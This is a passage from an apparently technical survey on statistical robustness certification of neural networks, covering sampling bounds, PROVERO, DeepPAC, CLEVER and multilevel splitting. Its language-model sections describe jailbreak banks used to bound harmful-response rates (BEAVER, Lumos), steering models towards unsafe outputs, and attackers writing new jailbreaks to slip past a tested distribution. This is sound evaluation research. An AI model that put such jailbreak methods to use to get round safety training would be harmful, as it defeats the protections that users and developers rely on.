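Cohen and colleagues suggest protecting against this by certifying a smaller radius, within which the top class keeps a clear lead. In the example, the class keeps at least 75% of the votes for any move of up to about 0.83, and PREDICT with 100 copies then returns the correct class about 97% of the time.

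The damage from an abstention depends on what the system does next. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) studies attackers who interfere with training so that they can later trigger abstentions. If the system falls back on a simpler model without a certificate, for example, the attackers can lower the quality of its answers. If it sends these cases to a human reviewer, they can create more cases than the reviewer can handle.

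### Abstention by design

Some classifiers abstain by design, even when there is no sampling error. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a method by Fischer and colleagues for image segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. The smoothed network labels a pixel only if the top class's share of predictions under noise exceeds a chosen threshold of at least one half. With a threshold of 0.75 and σ = 0.25, the theorem gives every labelled pixel a certified radius of at least 0.17. More samples would not remove the abstentions on the other pixels, because their true shares are too low.

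Däubener and colleagues instead let the base network answer "uncertain" and count this as an extra class in the vote. They derive two radii for each input. Within the smaller one, the smoothed classifier keeps returning the same confident class. Within the larger one, it returns either that class or "uncertain", but never a different class. For example, if the top class has 60% of the votes, "uncertain" has 30% and the runner-up has 10%, the radii are about 0.39σ and 1.28σ. For one of their CIFAR-10 classifiers, 14.0% of the images had the stronger guarantee at radius 0.8 and 24.4% had the weaker one. The weaker guarantee is enough if only wrong answers do harm, but not if an attacker gains from forcing an abstention.

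In derandomized smoothing, the base network can decline to vote on a single modified copy of the input. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) defends against an attacker who can change every pixel within a small square. The base network receives one narrow column of the image at a time, and the program counts the votes over all column positions. Because the count is exact and a fixed rule breaks ties, the smoothed classifier always returns a class, but that class may have no certificate if its vote lead is too small.

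The handwritten digits in their experiments are 28 pixels wide, so there are 28 column positions. With columns two pixels wide, a patch five pixels wide touches six positions. An attacker could switch six votes from the correct class to a rival, so a certificate needs a lead of at least 12 votes, or 13 if ties go to the rival. Suppose 18 columns vote for the correct class and the other ten, which are blank, all vote for the same wrong class. The lead is eight votes, which is too small for a certificate. If the network abstains on the blank columns, the lead is 18 and the certificate holds.

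In tests with patches of 5 × 5 pixels, using the best column width for each version, this option raised certified accuracy from 22.2% to 53.2% on the digits but only from 57.4% to 58.1% on CIFAR-10. Levine and Feizi suggest this is because columns of a digit image are often entirely black, while a column of a photograph always contains some information.

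## Bounds on the share of failing inputs

Randomized smoothing certifies a majority vote over many noisy copies of an input. A user who wants to deploy the network on its own, without the vote, can also test it on random samples, but the samples then support a weaker claim:

With confidence 1 − δ, at most a share θ of the inputs drawn from a distribution D make the network fail.

D is a rule for drawing inputs at random. It might draw points uniformly from the perturbation set around one image, or draw from the photographs a camera produces. Many papers write the permitted share of failing inputs as epsilon, but robustness papers also use epsilon for distance, so this report uses θ for the share.

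A bound on the share of failing inputs has two hedges, "most inputs" and "probably", while a smoothing certificate has only "probably". Smoothing also starts from a bound on a share, in its case a share of votes, but its theorem covers every nearby input because vote shares change only gradually as the input moves. An unsmoothed network's answer can change abruptly from one point to the next, so a low failure rate around an image doesn't rule out a failure at a particular point.

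### How many samples the claim needs

Suppose a tester draws n independent inputs from D and none of them fails. If the true failing share were above θ, each draw would pass with probability below 1 − θ, and all n would pass with probability below (1 − θ)ⁿ. This is at most e^(−θn), which is no larger than δ if

n ≥ ln(1/δ)/θ.

For θ = 0.0001 and δ = 0.001, ln(1/δ) is 6.908, so the tester needs about 69,000 samples. This count doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of input values.

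Raising the confidence by lowering δ from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of samples. Lowering θ, the bound on the share of failing inputs, to one in a billion would take 6.9 billion samples, even with δ still at 0.001.

If k of the n samples fail, the bound is the share p that solves

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summing over i from 0 to k.

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures when the true share is p. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound from the smoothing procedure, used as an upper limit on failures. Each failure raises the number of samples that a 0.01% bound requires:

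| Failures observed | Samples needed for θ = 0.0001 and δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 69,100 |
| 1 | about 92,300 |
| 2 | about 112,300 |
| 10 | about 241,300 |

The tester has to choose one row in advance because a second chance to pass raises the risk of a false claim, as it does with repeated smoothing runs.

The samples must also play no part in choosing the network. If developers test M networks on the same samples and keep the best, they need ln(M/δ)/θ samples, so choosing among 1,000 candidates doubles the number from 69,000 to 138,000.

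Some papers use looser formulas. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (Walker and Lomuscio, 2024) starts from a Hoeffding bound, which adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed error rate. With 69,000 samples and no failures, the Hoeffding bound is 0.7%, about seventy times the binomial bound of 0.01%. Lowering it to 0.01% would take 345 million samples.

### The claim depends on the distribution

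Network B from the first section fails only in one corner of its square. The failing share depends entirely on how often D picks that corner:

| How D picks inputs | Share on which Network B fails |
|---|---|
| Uniformly from the square | 0.0078% |
| Normal noise around (0, 0) with σ = 0.5, not limited to the square | 0.26% |
| One of the square's four corners at random | 25% |
| Always the corner (1, 1) | 100% |

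The claim that at most 0.01% of inputs fail is therefore true of Network B under the uniform distribution and false under the other three. Even under the uniform distribution, a tester probably could not confirm it with 69,000 samples, because about five of them would fail.

If a worst-case proof shows that no input in the perturbation set fails, the failing share is zero for every distribution over that set. *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* (2020) proves that the margin holding for all but a given share of inputs is never smaller than the worst-case margin, and that the two are equal when the permitted share is zero.

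### Why a tiny share leaves room for an attacker

In two dimensions, an attacker has to find a small triangle of failing inputs in a square. With thousands of input values, a network can withstand almost all random perturbations and still be easy to attack.

Suppose the margin is a linear function of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, with weights of equal size w. An attacker who moves every value by epsilon in the worst direction lowers the margin by 3,072 × epsilon × w. Random changes between −epsilon and epsilon mostly cancel, so their total effect has a standard deviation of only 32 × epsilon × w. The attacker can lower the margin by 96 of these standard deviations.

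If the margin at the original image is six standard deviations, about one random perturbation in a billion changes the class. A test with 69,000 samples would almost certainly find no failures, which would correctly support the bound that at most 0.01% of perturbations fail. But if a perturbation of size epsilon can shift the margin by up to 96 standard deviations, an attacker needs only a sixteenth of epsilon to change the class, which is half a brightness level when epsilon is 8/255.

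### PROVERO

PROVERO, the tool that Baluta and colleagues present in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, checks whether the share of failing inputs is at most θ. The user sets this threshold and a tolerance η. If the true share is at most θ, it returns "Yes" with probability at least 1 − δ. If the share is above θ + η, it returns "No" with at least the same probability. It guarantees nothing for shares between θ and θ + η, so a "Yes" is evidence only that the share is at most θ + η. Baluta and colleagues set both θ and η to 0.001 in their robustness experiments, so a "Yes" there supports a limit of 0.2%.

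A simpler test could reach the same limit, with δ = 0.01 as in those experiments, by drawing 2,303 samples and accepting the network if none failed. However, a network that fails on 0.1% of inputs would pass this test only one time in ten, while PROVERO accepts it at least 99% of the time.

Estimating the share directly, and precisely enough to achieve this in every case, takes more than 55 million samples for θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. For a network that needs 71 milliseconds per input, that is over 1,000 hours on a graphics processor. PROVERO saves samples by trying easier tests first. If the true share is 0.3, it might first test whether the share is below 0.03 or above 0.06, and then whether it is below 0.15 or above 0.25. The second test shows that the share is above 0.25, well above θ, so PROVERO can stop after 4,246 samples. If the easier tests don't give an answer, PROVERO moves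 the test values closer to θ. It divides δ among all the tests so that the total risk stays within the limit.

Baluta and colleagues applied PROVERO to 33 classifiers of handwritten digits and five ImageNet classifiers with about 15 to 50 million units. For each image, they looked for the largest epsilon at which PROVERO still answered "Yes", and called it the adversarial hardness. They compared it with the smallest change that each of two attacks needed to succeed. The attacks were PGD, a gradient attack like the one tried on Network B, and C&W, named after Carlini and Wagner. For one network trained with a robustness method called DiffAI, the correlations were 0.96 with PGD and 0.75 with C&W. For a larger network trained with the same method, they were 0.69 and 0.39.

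Baluta and colleagues suggest comparing networks by adversarial hardness because it doesn't depend on a particular attack. They caution that it differs from the distance to the nearest counterexample, and two quantities can be strongly correlated yet far apart in value.

### DeepPAC

Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning*, compared PROVERO's radii with PGD's counterexamples on 12 classifiers of digits. In most cases, PROVERO accepted a radius of more than 100 brightness levels out of 255, which was larger than the radius at which PGD had already found a counterexample. They conclude that PROVERO's radii are too large. That is true if the radii are read as worst-case radii, but the counterexamples don't refute PROVERO's claim. With a permitted share of 1%, a network can pass and still have a nearby counterexample, as in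 the linear example above.

Their own tool, DeepPAC, uses the size of the margin at each sample, while PROVERO uses only whether the sample passed. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a name for claims with these two hedges. DeepPAC works in three steps:

1. It draws random points from the perturbation set and records the network's margins.
2. It fits a linear function to the margins, choosing the coefficients so that the largest error on any sample, λ, is as small as possible.
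3. It subtracts λ from the linear function and computes the minimum over the whole perturbation set, as CROWN does with its linear bound.

If the minimum is positive, Li, Sun and colleagues call the network "PAC-model robust".

The second step relies on scenario optimisation, a technique from control engineering for problems with infinitely many constraints. The solver uses only the constraints from a random sample, and a theorem limits how many of the others the solution can violate. If the fit has v adjustable numbers and the sample contains at least

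(2/θ) × (ln(1/δ) + v)

points, then with confidence 1 − δ the network stays within λ of the linear function on all but a share θ of the perturbation set. With two inputs there are four adjustable numbers (three coefficients and λ), so θ = 0.01 and δ = 0.001 require 2,182 points. For digit images, fitting everything at once would involve 7,065 numbers and more than 10 gigabytes of memory. DeepPAC therefore fits a rough function first and then refines only its largest coefficients on new samples.

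In the linear example, DeepPAC would recover the margin exactly and find the failing corner, even if every sample passed. It would not certify Network A, although the network is robust. The best linear fit there is about 0.83 + s/3 with λ = 0.33, and subtracting λ gives −0.17 at the corner (−1, −1).

The method can also call a network robust when a counterexample exists, because the linear function may be wrong on a share θ of the perturbation set. Network B's spike covers only 0.125% of the square, so a fit that ignored it would still satisfy the definition with θ = 0.01. PAC-model robustness therefore implies only a bound on the share of failing inputs.

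On the digit classifiers, DeepPAC's radii mostly fell between those that ERAN could prove and those at which PGD attacks succeeded. Raising the permitted share of failing inputs or lowering the confidence changed DeepPAC's radius by at most one brightness level on 15 combinations of CIFAR-10 image and network. The quality of the linear fit apparently matters much more than the share or confidence chosen.

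DeepPAC also scaled to two ImageNet classifiers with about 25 million parameters each, at a radius of four brightness levels. With images from ten classes, it certified 30 of 50 images for one network and 29 for the other, using 121,600 samples and about half an hour per image. PGD found one counterexample for each network, leaving about 20 images undecided for each. When all 1,000 classes counted as possible wrong answers, DeepPAC certified only 10 and 6 images.

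A failed certificate can also expose a real counterexample. Li, Sun and colleagues tested a commercial image recognition service from Baidu, with access only to its labels and scores. After 49,600 samples, the linear function's minimum was negative. They submitted the image at that minimum, and the service changed its top label from "dandelion" to "sky".

### PROVEN and its 99.99%

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports certificates with "99.99% confidence" without drawing any samples. It starts with the linear lower bound that CROWN or a related method has proven for the whole perturbation set, then works out how often that bound is positive if the input changes are random.

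Let m be the value of the linear bound at the original image and A its list of coefficients. A worst-case proof needs m to exceed epsilon times the sum of the absolute coefficients. If the changes are instead independent, symmetric around zero and no larger than epsilon, Hoeffding's inequality gives

probability that the margin is positive ≥ 1 − exp(−m²/(2 epsilon² ‖A‖²)),

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. The probability is at least 99.99% if m is at least 4.29 × epsilon × ‖A‖. For 3,072 equal coefficients, the worst-case proof needs 55.4 × epsilon × ‖A‖, because it can't count on changes cancelling out.

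The 99.99% is thus a minimum share of random perturbations that leave the class unchanged. In the notation above, θ is 0.0001, and δ is zero because the calculation is deterministic and doesn't rely on sampling. Up to one perturbation in 10,000 may still change the class, and an attacker could choose such a perturbation every time. Weng and colleagues describe the result as giving up 0.01% of confidence compared with a worst-case certificate, which could be misread as a 99.99% probability that the network is robust.

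The gain in radius was much smaller than the factor of 13 that equal coefficients would suggest:

| Network (ReLU, CROWN bounds) | Worst-case radius | Radius at 99.99% | Radius at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers of 20 units | 0.02746 | 0.04912 | 0.05307 |
| Digits, 4 layers of 1,024 units | 0.00962 | 0.01288 | 0.01295 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 units | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 0.00210 |

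For the largest network, requiring 99.99% of perturbations to pass rather than 5% made almost no difference. This is probably because CROWN's linear bound becomes looser as epsilon grows, and beyond a certain radius it is negative almost everywhere.

Weng and colleagues also tried normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of at most a third of epsilon. These results are approximate, because the linear bound holds only inside the perturbation set and normal noise can fall outside it. At the largest allowed standard deviation, each value stays inside 99.7% of the time. But a digit image has 784 values, so if they vary independently, only about 12% of noisy images lie entirely inside.

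### Conformal prediction

The methods so far check a single class label. An image segmentation network labels every pixel, so a useful claim has to cover all the pixel labels together. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction because proof methods don't scale to these networks.

Their procedure draws m perturbed images at random and gives each a score for how far the network's output lies from a reference. It sorts the scores and takes the ℓ-th smallest as a threshold. A new image from the same distribution will then fall within the threshold with probability above 1 − θ, at a confidence of

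1 − betacdf(1 − θ; ℓ, m + 1 − ℓ),

where betacdf is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution. This is the binomial bound in another form. If ℓ = m, the threshold is the largest observed score, and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − θ)^m, the same as for a test with no failures. If ℓ = m − 1, it matches a test with one failure. A binomial test fixes the limit and counts the samples that exceed it, while conformal prediction fixes the count and finds the limit.

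The basic conformal guarantee combines the share of failing inputs and the confidence in that share into one number, which can make it look stronger than it is. With 9,999 samples and the largest score as the threshold, the next image's score falls within the threshold with probability 99.99%. But this probability is an average over all the samples one might have drawn. For the user's own threshold, the confidence that at most 0.01% of images exceed it is only 63%. Hashemi and colleagues avoid this problem by stating the share and the confidence separately.

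They use the threshold to construct a region that contains the network's scores for all classes at all pixels, for a share 1 − θ of the perturbed images. They call a pixel robust if the original class has the highest score everywhere in that region. Their formal definition of a robust pixel requires its label to stay the same under every allowed perturbation, but the guarantee covers only most perturbations from the chosen distribution.

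The region is hard to keep small, and a simple box around thousands of scores is far too loose. Hashemi and colleagues had earlier trained a small network to imitate the large one, computed the exact set of outputs the small network could produce, and enlarged that set by the conformal bound on the imitation error. This approach ran out of time or memory when the perturbations covered more of the image. Their new version needs no training because it replaces the small network with a convex region around sampled outputs. They report much tighter results on street scenes and medical images, for perturbations of the entire image.

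When smoothing is applied to segmentation, the chances of error add up over the pixels. Hashemi and colleagues argue that smoothing therefore works poorly there, but the loss is moderate. Dividing an alpha of 0.001 among a million pixels reduces the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify from 3.81σ to about 3.53σ, although fewer pixels with close votes will be certified.

### From one image to all images

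A bound for one image doesn't show how the network behaves on other images. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) points out that certifying every image in a dataset gives only an estimate of robustness for images outside it. Its method instead proves a property of the entire input domain.

In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) also use sampling, but they draw new images from a generator, a program with random components that they fit to examples of each class, because drawing pixel values uniformly would produce meaningless noise. They estimate the share of generated images for which more than a chosen fraction of perturbations fail, and use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error from sampling only some of the images.

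The failing share around a single image is often too small to observe, so Li, Zhao and colleagues also estimate it indirectly. They assume that the margins of the perturbed images follow a normal distribution, and calculate from its mean and standard deviation how often the margin is negative. For Networks A and B, the mean is about 0.79 and the standard deviation about 0.38, so this method predicts that about 1.9% of inputs fail. The true shares are zero and 0.0078%. The central limit theorem justifies the assumption when a network has many inputs, but these networks have only two. Li, Zhao and colleagues check some estimates with a second method, which repeatedly selects the perturbations closest to failing and creates new ones near them. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't cover errors in these local estimates.

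Proofs can reduce the number of samples needed. If a verifier has proven that the network is correct on regions that make up 90% of D, a 0.01% bound overall requires only a 0.1% bound on the remaining 10%, which takes about 6,900 samples from that part instead of 69,000 from all of D. Walker and Lomuscio derive a bound for the case where the samples come from all of D. Their explicit formula improves on Hoeffding's by a factor of at most √2, even if the proofs cover all of D. The formula also requires knowing how much of D the proven regions contain, which is hard to determine for real images.

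### Language models

A language model's answer is usually random, so even a single prompt has a failure rate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the probability that a model gives a harmful response to a given prompt. There are too many possible responses to check them all. Sampling them and applying the Clopper–Pearson bound works for the upper limit. The lower limit, however, is usually zero, because well-trained models rarely give harmful responses. The paper's method therefore steers the model towards harmful responses, which gives a higher lower limit that is still rigorous. Such a limit can refute a developer's claim that failures are rarer than a stated rate.

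*BEAVER* (2025) applies the same idea to a distribution of prompts. Following earlier work by Chaudhary and colleagues, it combines a request with an adversarial instruction from a bank of jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get around a model's safety training. The tool computes deterministic bounds for each sampled prompt and counts any prompt it can't settle as not risky, so the resulting share can only be too low. In a privacy test, this gave a certificate of failure for each of five models, with at least 42% of the adversarial contexts risky at 95% confidence.

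An average over prompts can hide large differences between them. *Lumos* (2025) gives separate bounds for ten prompts, each combined with 50 random jailbreaks. For the model Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the probability of a safe response was at most 21% on three prompts and at least 75% on six others. The average lower bound, 52%, is far from the values for almost all of these prompts. A lower bound can also be low because the evidence is limited. On one prompt, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had a lower bound of 60% with jailbreaks and only 21% without them, but the upper bound was 100% in both cases, so the figures don't show that jailbreaks made the model safer.

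*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds the error rate of a model that judges another model's responses. The bound holds for all judges in a large set at once, so developers can tune the judge on the same samples that certify it. But the bound applies only if the judged model's weights, system prompt, decoding procedure and prompt distribution stay the same after certification.

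### When a bound on the share is enough

The best argument for these methods is how widely they apply. The sample-size formula doesn't depend on the network, so a tester can use it on a language model or a closed commercial service that no verifier could handle. Baluta and colleagues also argue that many practical requirements are about rates anyway, such as proposed limits on how often a self-driving car's perception system may fail.

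The bounds suit accidental changes best. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes robustness to deliberate attacks from robustness to corruption, meaning unintended changes such as blur, rain or transmission errors. Rain isn't chosen to make the network fail, so a bound on the failing share is the right guarantee if D describes the weather well. The difficulty is choosing D, because a network tested on light rain may fail more often in a storm.

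Even without an attacker, a system with a failing share of 0.01% can fail 100 times a day if it processes a million inputs a day. The acceptable share therefore depends on how often people use the system and how serious each failure is.

A bound on the share of failing inputs limits only attackers who search at random. At a failing share of 0.01%, someone who tries random perturbations has a 63% chance of finding a failure within 10,000 attempts. An attacker who can follow the gradient, as in the linear example, may need only a few attempts. For language models, an attacker can also write a new jailbreak that the tester's distribution doesn't contain. The tester can add it to the distribution and test again, but the new bound may not hold for the next jailbreak.

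## Estimates with no bound on their error

The bounds on the share of failing inputs hold at a stated confidence because a theorem links the number of samples to the chance of a wrong claim. Other methods also sample inputs, but the number they report, such as a safe radius or a failure probability, is a statistical estimate with no bound on its error.

### CLEVER

CLEVER estimates how far an input can move before a classifier changes its answer. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as a score that works for any neural network classifier, scales to ImageNet and doesn't depend on a particular attack.

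The score builds on a theorem. Take the margin between the correct class and one other class. Its gradient at a point shows how fast it changes there, and the largest size (norm) of the gradient within a distance R of the input is the local Lipschitz constant, L. The classifier cannot switch to that other class within a distance of

min(margin at the input / L, R).

The certifier that Murray tested uses the same rule with a proven upper limit on L. CLEVER estimates L from samples instead:

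1. Draw 1,024 random points within the distance R, compute the gradient norm at each, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima from 512,000 gradients.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. Under this distribution, a maximum is at most y with probability exp(−((a − y)/b)^c), and never exceeds a.
4. Take the fitted value of a as the estimate of L.
5. Divide the margin by a, and cap the result at R.

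For a score that covers every class, the program repeats the calculation for each wrong class and takes the smallest result.

The theorem requires a value at least as large as L, but step 4 gives an estimate that may be smaller. If the estimate is too small, the score is too large, and a counterexample may lie inside the radius.

The choice of the reverse Weibull distribution comes from extreme value theory. If the maximum of a growing number of random draws settles into a stable distribution after rescaling, that distribution must belong to one of three families, and only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper bound. The theory doesn't establish how close 1,024 draws come to this limit. Weng and colleagues checked the fit with a standard statistical test, which found no significant mismatch for close to 100% of images. But the test checks the maxima that the program observed, while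 L depends on the steepest point, which the program may never have sampled.

If an attack finds a counterexample closer than the score, the score is not a valid lower bound. On Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, the score exceeded the Euclidean distance of a counterexample found by the C&W attack on 15% to 25% of 100 images, depending on which wrong class the attack targeted. The gaps were fairly small, and for two other ImageNet networks the share was at most 4%.

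Some averages for smaller networks look worse. For a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer and the runner-up class as the target, the attack found counterexamples at an average distance of 0.262, while the average score was 0.599. These comparisons reveal only some of the errors, because a stronger attack might find closer counterexamples.

### The dispute over masked gradients

In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He showed how a network with uninformative gradients (gradient masking) can get an excellent CLEVER score without being robust.

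His example rounds every input value to one of a fixed number of levels before the network processes it. Suppose a network has a single input x and the margin 0.5 − x, and the test input is 0. The class changes at x = 0.5. If the program first rounds x up to a multiple of 1/255, the class changes at about 0.498 instead. But the margin is now constant except where it jumps between levels. Every sampled gradient is zero, so CLEVER returns its maximum score, R. Weng and colleagues used R = 5 in their experiments, which is about ten times the true distance in this example.

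The theorem doesn't cover a function with jumps, since such a function has no finite Lipschitz constant. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a very steep ramp, so that the theorem applies. If the ramps take up one billionth of each step, there is about a 99.95% chance that all 512,000 samples miss them, in which case the score is still 5. The true L is a billion, for which the theorem gives a radius of 0.0000000005.

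He also argued that the same thing can happen by accident. An S-shaped activation function can be so flat at some inputs that the computer rounds its gradient to zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user with a good score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the measurement failed.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that they intended the score for designers who know how their network processes its input. A designer who knows about the staircase can compute gradients as though it returned its input unchanged. In the one-input example, every gradient then has size 1 and the score is 0.5. This is far better than 5 but still slightly above the true distance of 0.498, because these gradients belong to a different function from the one the network computes.

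They tested this correction on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier, using coarser colours and JPEG compression, two input transformations that hide gradients. The scores were 19% to 28% lower than without the transformations, so hiding the gradients no longer raised the score. They concluded that the correction resolved Goodfellow's concerns.

The reply answers the staircase example, but Goodfellow's objection about silent failures remains. He had already granted that CLEVER may give reasonable estimates to users who know what hides their gradients and can remove it. The team notes that it avoids flat final units by using the class scores from before the last transformation, but S-shaped units deeper in the network can still flatten out.

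The same paper extends CLEVER to networks with smooth activation functions by also using the gradient's rate of change. If b is the gradient norm at the input and a is the largest norm of the second derivatives nearby, the radius is

(−b + √(b² + 2a × margin)) / a, again capped at R.

The program can compute b exactly, but it estimates a from samples with the same extreme-value method, so the new score has the same weakness. Weng and colleagues accurately call CLEVER "a score of estimated lower bound".

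### Adaptive multilevel splitting

CLEVER estimates a distance. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate the share of inputs that fail, including shares too small for plain sampling. They use adaptive multilevel splitting, which turns one very rare event into a chain of more common ones:

1. Draw 10,000 random points from the chosen distribution and compute their margins.
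2. Set a level such that 10% of the points have margins at or below it.
3. Discard the other points, and copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by 1,000 random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the perturbation set or takes the margin above the level.
5. Set a new, lower level in the same way, and repeat until the level reaches zero.

The estimate is the product of the shares that survived at each level. For example, if 10% survive at each of six levels and 30% at the last, the estimated failing share is three in ten million.

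If no input fails, the level never reaches zero, so the program stops and returns zero once the running product falls below a cut-off. A result of zero means only that this search found no counterexamples. When the result is above zero, it comes with counterexamples that anyone can check.

Webb and colleagues tested the splitting method on 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verifiers had already established that 172 of the properties had counterexamples and 328 held. The method found a counterexample for each of the 172 and returned zero for all 328. Plain sampling with ten billion points missed eight of the 172. A typical run of the splitting method took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling.

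On a CIFAR-100 classifier with about two million parameters, the estimates also agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to work. The estimates can reveal trends that a yes-or-no answer hides. For example, a digit classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1 started to become less robust to changes of 0.3 after about 20 rounds of training.

Less is known about the method's error when failures are very rare. Bréhier and colleagues proved in 2015 that the estimate is right on average if the points at each level are a perfect sample of the region below it and no single margin value has a positive probability. In practice, the copies start from a limited number of survivors, and a finite number of steps may not spread them out evenly. Webb and colleagues found that the bias was larger for rarer failures and when more points survived each level.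 They could measure it only for failing shares above about three in ten million, because they needed plain sampling for comparison. Work such as *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) studies the method's random error, but an asymptotic variance describes the limit of very many points rather than a particular run.

Network B from the first section breaks the second condition, because its margin is exactly 0.5 on half of the square. The level would get stuck at 0.5, since fewer than 10% of the points have a lower margin. A small change removes this tie but exposes a worse problem. With s = x1 + x2 as before, let

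C(x) = 0.5 − 0.1 ReLU(−s) + ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) − 200 ReLU(s − 1.99).

The margin now falls gently from 0.5 to 0.3 towards the corner (−1, −1). It still drops to −0.5 at the opposite corner, (1, 1), but the spike is narrower, and about one point in 1.28 million fails.

The first level is at a margin of about 0.39. Among 10,000 random points, about 1,000 near (−1, −1) fall below it, but the chance that any point in the spike does is only about 2.4%. In the other 97.6% of runs, all the surviving points are near (−1, −1). If no step moves a coordinate by more than 1.5, none of them can reach the spike, because every position in between has a margin above the level. The points gather around (−1, −1), where the margin never falls below 0.3. With a cut-off of one in a trillion, the program stops after about a dozen levels and returns zero.

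At these settings, a single level takes ten million runs of the network, which would have found about eight failures if spent on plain random points. Multilevel splitting relies on the margin to guide the points towards failures, but here the margin leads them away. The network is artificial, and the car results show that the method can work very well, but a user can't tell from the program's output which situation they are in.

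The example also limits one of Webb and colleagues' claims. A robust image always gets a zero, so the share of images with a zero is an upper bound on the share that are robust, apart from the error of sampling only some of the images. Webb and colleagues write that lowering the cut-off can make this bound arbitrarily tight, but for Network C, a lower cut-off only makes most runs continue longer before they return zero.

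### Rare outputs of language models

Developers may want to know how often a language model produces a harmful output that never appeared in testing. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a small version of this problem by estimating how often a model given random input picks a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely next one. They used models with one, two and four layers and tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. For reference values, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs.

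"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two main approaches. One of them, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution that favours the target token, then corrects for the change. If an input is a thousand times likelier under the new distribution, a success on it counts for only a thousandth. The estimate is right on average, but it is often zero when the search finds no input that triggers the token. According to the paper, estimating these probabilities is at least as hard as finding examples for adversarial training.

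The other approach extrapolates from the network's activations (its internal values). Quadratic Logit Decomposition splits each sampled activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, so the 65,536 samples give 4.3 billion artificial ones. The calculation assumes the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q against the reference p with the loss

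p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, so the loss penalises underestimates, the unsafe errors, more heavily. The loss is not finite when the estimate q is zero, so each method's results were first adjusted with a function fitted to the reference probabilities. Importance sampling tended to beat extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling. But a user with a new model would not have the reference values needed for this adjustment.

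*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a loss that stays finite at zero and needs no such adjustment. It also applies multilevel splitting to activations, which avoids searching through text. On the same benchmark, which method did better depended on the loss. When the loss penalized underestimates and overestimates about equally, multilevel splitting did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with it on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating is the safer error in a safety test, but nobody has proven that this tendency holds beyond the models in these experiments.

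The reference values are also uncertain. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its reference value has a standard error of about 48%. The errors of the estimates are much larger. Their spread across tokens ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten, or factors of about 4 to more than 1,000.

Other recent work covers full responses and larger deployments. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 method by Angell and colleagues that steers a model towards unsafe responses to a fixed prompt and uses importance sampling to correct for the steering. In 2025 Jones and colleagues used extreme value theory, as CLEVER does, to forecast from a small evaluation how risks grow in deployment. Parulekar and Liu call their own estimates diagnostic evidence and say that their method is not formal safety certification. They test it only on models with one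 to four layers.

### A test for error control

A statistical bound differs from an estimate in having a theorem, with conditions that a user can check, that limits how often the number errs in the unsafe direction. An error is unsafe when it makes a radius too large or a failure probability too small.

The binomial bound passes this test. It requires the tester to draw independent samples from the stated distribution and fix the rules in advance, both of which the tester controls. DeepPAC, the tool by Li and colleagues, also passes, because its sample-size formula holds for any network. If its linear fit to the margins is poor, DeepPAC certifies less but doesn't make false claims more often.

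The methods in this section have theorems too, but these leave the unsafe error open:

| Method | What researchers have proven | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVER | The radius is safe if L is the true maximum gradient norm or larger | A limit on how often the fitted value falls below the true maximum |
| Adaptive multilevel splitting | The estimate is right on average if sampling at each level is perfect and margins have no ties | A way to check the sampling, and a limit on low estimates |
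| Importance sampling | The estimate is right on average if the weights are exact and the new distribution can produce every failing input | A limit on low estimates |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | The estimate is right on average if the two parts of the activation are independent | A way to check independence, and a limit on low estimates |

Being right on average is a weak guarantee for estimates of rare events. For example, a method would meet it by returning zero in 39 of 40 runs and 40 times the true probability in the other.

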